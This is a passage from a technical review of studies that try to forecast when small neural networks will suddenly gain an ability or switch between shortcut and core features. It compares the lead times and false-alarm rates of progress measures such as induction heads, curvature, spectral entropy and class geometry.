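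A rule based on training loss also reached a rank correlation of 0.977 when Howe chose the best threshold in hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it signalled the change 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, on which the internal measure did no better. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and now requires both rank correlation and lead.

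The networks' copying improved slightly before the sudden jump, but the timing of this improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (rank correlation −0.03). Well before the jump, therefore, the head's formation carried information about the jump's timing that this measure of behaviour did not.

Howe estimated that behaviour would change 975 steps after the alarm and used 15 of the runs to measure the error in this estimate. The resulting interval was 300 steps wide and contained the change in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, the forecast interval would be the 1,750-step range in which all 30 runs changed, so the alarm narrowed it by a factor of about six.

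Howe then froze the rule and trained new networks. In the first blind test, which used wider networks and text with less repetition, all ten networks changed within the predicted interval. In the second, for which Howe generated a new language, nine of ten did. All 20 alarms came before the change, with median leads of about 1,000 steps, and none of the six blocked networks triggered an alarm.

These results answer the hindsight objection for one well-understood ability in small models. But the fixed lead of 975 steps depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate (the step size), the gap between the alarm and the change became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

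Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable pattern. The alarm came 74% to 90% of the way to the change, with a median of 84%. From this, Howe derived a second rule, which predicts that the change will come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, with a new learning rate, the rule was right in all five runs.

This rule is more general but less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it puts the change in behaviour anywhere from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That range is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps over which all 30 of the original runs changed. The rule therefore adds little in familiar settings, where there is already a record of earlier runs, and is more useful in new settings without one.

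Public language models show the same order of events, but they can't be used to test whether a progress measure predicts when behaviour will change. Howe examined seven sets of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and the previous-token head formed before induction in all of them. In OLMo-2, it had formed by one billion training tokens, when the model still could not copy. But all five Pythia models acquired induction at about the same point, roughly 2.1 billion tokens, so there was no variation in timing between runs to predict.

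A model can also lose an ability later in training, so forecasting when the ability will arrive doesn't establish that it will last. The smallest Pythia model Howe examined had an induction score of 0.93 early in training but only 0.36 at 67 billion tokens.

### When the precursor grows for another reason

The first set of blocked networks included ten that trained on text without repetition and five that had only one layer, which makes induction impossible. None of the 15 triggered an alarm. In the ten without repetition, this was because the previous-token head never formed, which surprised Howe. The head had no use in this language apart from induction. Its absence made these networks easy to tell apart from the successful ones.

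Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. In ten blocked networks, the head formed because it helped with this prediction. The original rule raised a false alarm in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe had predicted this failure and fixed a second rule beforehand, which raises an alarm only if the same evaluation shows both that the head has formed and that copying has begun to improve. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that could learn induction, its alarms came in the same order as the changes in behaviour, a median of 1,900 steps earlier. The copying signal alone gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs.

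The combined rule uses some information about behaviour, so it does not warn of a change that is still completely hidden. Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the number of blocked runs is limited. If a rule raises no false alarms in ten runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Howe reports no false alarms from the combined rule in 33 blocked networks across the experiments, which lowers that limit to about 9%.

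A similar problem arises in the Boolean task, where the cue also moves the core weights early in training. The cue could set off an alarm based on those weights alone, so the alarm also needs to compare them with irrelevant weights.

### Failed runs that look more advanced than successful ones

Howe also scored forecasts on 466 existing grokking runs, on either modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. Under familiar training conditions, a rule that combined several internal measures worked well. On digits, its median lead time was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation.

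Howe fitted the rule to ordinary runs, but its warnings failed on runs where interventions had changed the timing of grokking, in some cases by controlling the weight norm. They failed because the interventions disturbed the features that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave median leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms. Combining such a probe with a limit on the weight norm, taken from earlier work rather than fitted to these runs, kept a lead of 12,400 steps.

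On modular arithmetic, no rule could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Some networks in the failed runs had built the right internal structure but still did not generalise, and these showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their behaviour changed. Raising the threshold can't help, because it excludes the successful networks first.

Going by Gning and Dohmatob's model, this could happen if leftover weight on noise features held test accuracy down while a measure of the core feature alone looked complete.

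Another of Howe's measures needed no labels and at first looked like the best in the study, with a lead of 34,200 steps. But on fresh runs, it raised false alarms in networks that never generalised. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the altered training conditions rather than the approach of generalisation.

### A plateau on which standard measures stayed flat

Progress measures can also fail by giving almost no warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks with four hidden layers to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The networks fitted their fixed training set of 304 examples, 267 of them distinct, early in training and generalised thousands of epochs later.

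In four of these runs, Lin and Wang computed restricted loss by keeping only the part of the output that follows the correct rule. It started to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values levelled off early. In the last hidden layer, the share of Fourier energy in the correct pattern stayed near zero until around when the model generalised.

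The networks might still have been learning something useful. To solve this task, a network can first detect whether each number is even or odd and then combine the two results. The measures that Lin and Wang report test for the combined pattern, so they could miss early progress on its parts. Even so, these runs show that a measure that closely tracks a mechanism in one task can give almost no warning of a change in behaviour in another.

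Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change by disturbing the training. At many points on the plateau, they copied the network, raised or lowered the copies' weight decay for 500 epochs, and then returned it to normal. They compared when each copy generalised with when the undisturbed network did.

Early in the plateau, the size of a change in weight decay had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later in the plateau, larger increases made generalisation earlier and larger decreases made it later. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the network with unchanged weight decay reached 90% test accuracy, while its accuracy was still at chance. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a slow fall in the norm doesn't explain the change.

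The experiment reveals a hidden change in the network, but in its present form it can't give advance warning of generalisation. To learn whether the effects are ordered at epoch 5,500, researchers have to keep training the copies until they generalise, which takes roughly another 4,000 epochs. By then the undisturbed network has usually generalised too. Faster hardware could train the copies ahead of the original, but then a single undisturbed copy would show when the original will generalise, and the other ten would be unnecessary.

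The choice of runs also leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 networks on this task, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. They used 30 that had a long plateau and a sharp rise. The 823 that fell short of 95% would have been a good source of negative runs, though some might have succeeded with more training. Disturbing them could show whether ordered effects also appear in networks that never generalise.

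### Curvature, entropy and class geometry

Three other signals from 2026 don't require researchers to know the final mechanism, so they avoid the first premise of the hindsight objection.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measures the curvature of the loss. Xu takes a gradient step on one batch and then another, then returns to the starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients don't change between steps, both orders lead to the same point. Greater curvature can push the two end points further apart. Xu counts it as a warning when this distance, adjusted for step size, exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial value.

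*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* uses spectral entropy to measure how evenly the activity in the last hidden layer is spread over directions. The entropy ranges from 1, when the spread is perfectly even, to 0, when all the variation lies along one direction.

The third signal, from *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026), is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes divided by the scatter within each class, measured on examples held out from training. It triggers an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

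The table shows results for one task per signal. SCAN is a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions.

| Signal | Task | Grokking runs with an earlier alarm | Lead in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature (Xu) | SCAN | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Spectral entropy (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*) | Modular addition | 10 of 10 | 1,020 on average |
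| Class geometry (Golwala) | Modular multiplication | 8 of 8 | 500 to 1,300 |

All three signals usually came before generalisation, but they were much worse at predicting when it would happen. In two of Xu's SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one network generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On a task about nested brackets, three runs with the same settings raised an alarm at step 200 and generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

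Xu reports that the lead on SCAN grows as the 1.18th power of the time to generalisation, with an almost perfect fit. The two are bound to be closely related, because the lead is the time to generalisation minus the time of the alarm, so the fit doesn't show that the alarm can predict when a run will generalise. If the alarm always came at step 1,000 and carried no information, runs that generalised at steps 1,800 and 115,000 would have leads of 800 and 114,000 steps, which gives an exponent of 1.19.

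How the change is defined can also create a long lead. In one of Xu's runs on brackets, test accuracy repeatedly rose above and fell below the 98% threshold. It first crossed the threshold at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but didn't stay above it for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. The lead is therefore zero steps if the change is defined as the first crossing, and 11,000 if it requires three evaluations in a row above the threshold.

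The entropy paper does offer a formula for the remaining time:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

The paper's reported average error of 4.1% is for predictions made one step before generalisation. For predictions in general, the 95% interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction, while the networks generalised at step 14,360 on average. For example, if the entropy is 0.1 above the threshold, the formula predicts about 5,500 more steps, with an interval from 0 to 11,500. The paper also reports a mean warning of 12,370 steps, measured from the first moment when the prediction was within 20% of the true date. That moment can be identified only after the network has generalised.

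The average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a rule that detects a sudden entropy drop of 0.05. The threshold of 0.609 can't explain this lead because it is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some generalised before they reached the threshold. On a task that combines permutations, the drop rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs.

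Golwala's signal doesn't predict when the change will happen. In a separate experiment with five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. The lead was 3,400 steps when training used 20% of the possible examples and 500 steps with 30%, but there was no lead with 40% or 50%. This is partly because the rule can't raise an alarm before it sets its baseline at step 3,000.

None of these results gives a reliable false-alarm rate. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew by a factor of 30 to 50 even in networks that never generalised, well above the factor of ten in the alarm rule, although the absolute limit of 20 might still have prevented an alarm. The entropy paper describes one clear false alarm, in a simple network without attention, where entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

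Every network in Golwala's main comparison generalised, so no false alarm was possible. In another experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value when the alarm went off, and two of three networks then failed to generalise within 20,000 steps. Such an alarm is therefore a forecast for a particular training schedule, and changing the schedule can make it wrong.

Golwala's comparison also leaves out test loss, an obvious alternative that could be tracked with the same labelled examples from outside the training set that the class-geometry signal uses. Golwala compared the signal with weight norm, which fell only after generalisation in all eight runs, and with an unstable measure of the gradient. Howe's results suggest that a loss-based rule might match the signal's ranking, but only a direct comparison would show which gives more warning.

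### A forecast of the switch towards a shortcut

One study has forecast a change in a network's use of a shortcut, but the change was towards the shortcut rather than away from it. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small image networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Every training image also had a coloured pixel that revealed the label, so λ was 1. In many runs, accuracy on images with and without the pixel rose together for a while. Then the network began to depend on the pixel, and accuracy on images without it fell behind.

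Monin tried to predict this gap from the training data alone. A simple classifier took nine quantities measured over the last 100 steps, such as training loss, confidence and weight norm, and predicted whether a lasting gap of more than five percentage points would appear within the next 200 steps.

The classifier was right 71% to 74% of the time on equal numbers of early and late periods from new networks, where guessing scores 50%. Elapsed time alone was no help. When Monin gave the classifier only the current values, without their recent history, its accuracy fell to 61% to 63%. On a different type of network, the full classifier was right only 58% of the time.

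The recent history mattered even more for false alarms. With it, the classifier raised an alarm at about 3% of the steps in runs where the gap never appeared, compared with 75% to 82% when it had only the current values. But a full run has about 11,700 steps at which the classifier could raise an alarm, so 3% is about 350 alarms per run. Under Howe's rules, a single alarm would make the whole run a false alarm.

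Monin also left out runs where the gap appeared in the first 500 steps, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which runs those were. The result still shows that ordinary training statistics can contain some warning of a switch to a shortcut. But it doesn't involve a progress measure for the core feature, and the warning covers at most 200 steps.

### No forecast yet of the switch from cue to core feature

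No published study appears to have forecast whether or when a network will switch from a cue to the core feature in an individual run. The closest is Khanh and Hoa's delay law, which did not predict the timing in their experiments with coloured borders. They also suggest watching the norm of the last layer, which fell 45% from its peak in those experiments while the norm of the whole network was still growing. They propose this as a sign that the network is leaving the shortcut, but they don't test it by setting a threshold and checking it against runs that keep the shortcut.

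False alarms would be a serious problem for forecasting this switch, because the core feature can grow without ever determining the network's answers. For example, with a perfect cue, an alarm based on decoded core correlation could go off in some of Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes networks even though their answers still followed the digit. The XOR weights in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof could also set off an alarm, since they grow steadily before a nearly perfect cue suppresses them.

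A network may also be unable to complete the switch, perhaps because it is too small. Even in Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head transformers, an alarm set to go off when a robust head formed would have done so in all 30 runs at λ = 0.9, including the seven that failed.

With a fixed training set, the network can memorise the minority examples instead of learning the core feature. The core feature may begin to grow while those examples still produce large errors, then stall once the network has memorised them. An early alarm would then be reasonable given the network's state at the time, but the predicted change in behaviour would not happen.

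The Boolean task would suit a proper test of forecasting, since its networks are small and researchers know the core feature exactly. They could choose a threshold for decoded core correlation on one set of runs, then apply it unchanged to new seeds and new values of λ while minority accuracy is still zero. The threshold would have to predict the change in behaviour better than elapsed time, adjusted for the expected slowdown at each λ. It would also have to predict better than training loss and minority loss, because both can fall before accuracy changes.

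The choice of failed runs would matter as much as the choice of measure. If the core feature hardly grows in networks trained from the start with a perfect cue, those networks may be too easy to recognise as failures, like Howe's networks without repeated text. Runs on small fixed training sets would be a harder test, because the core feature could start to grow in them as it does in a run that later succeeds.
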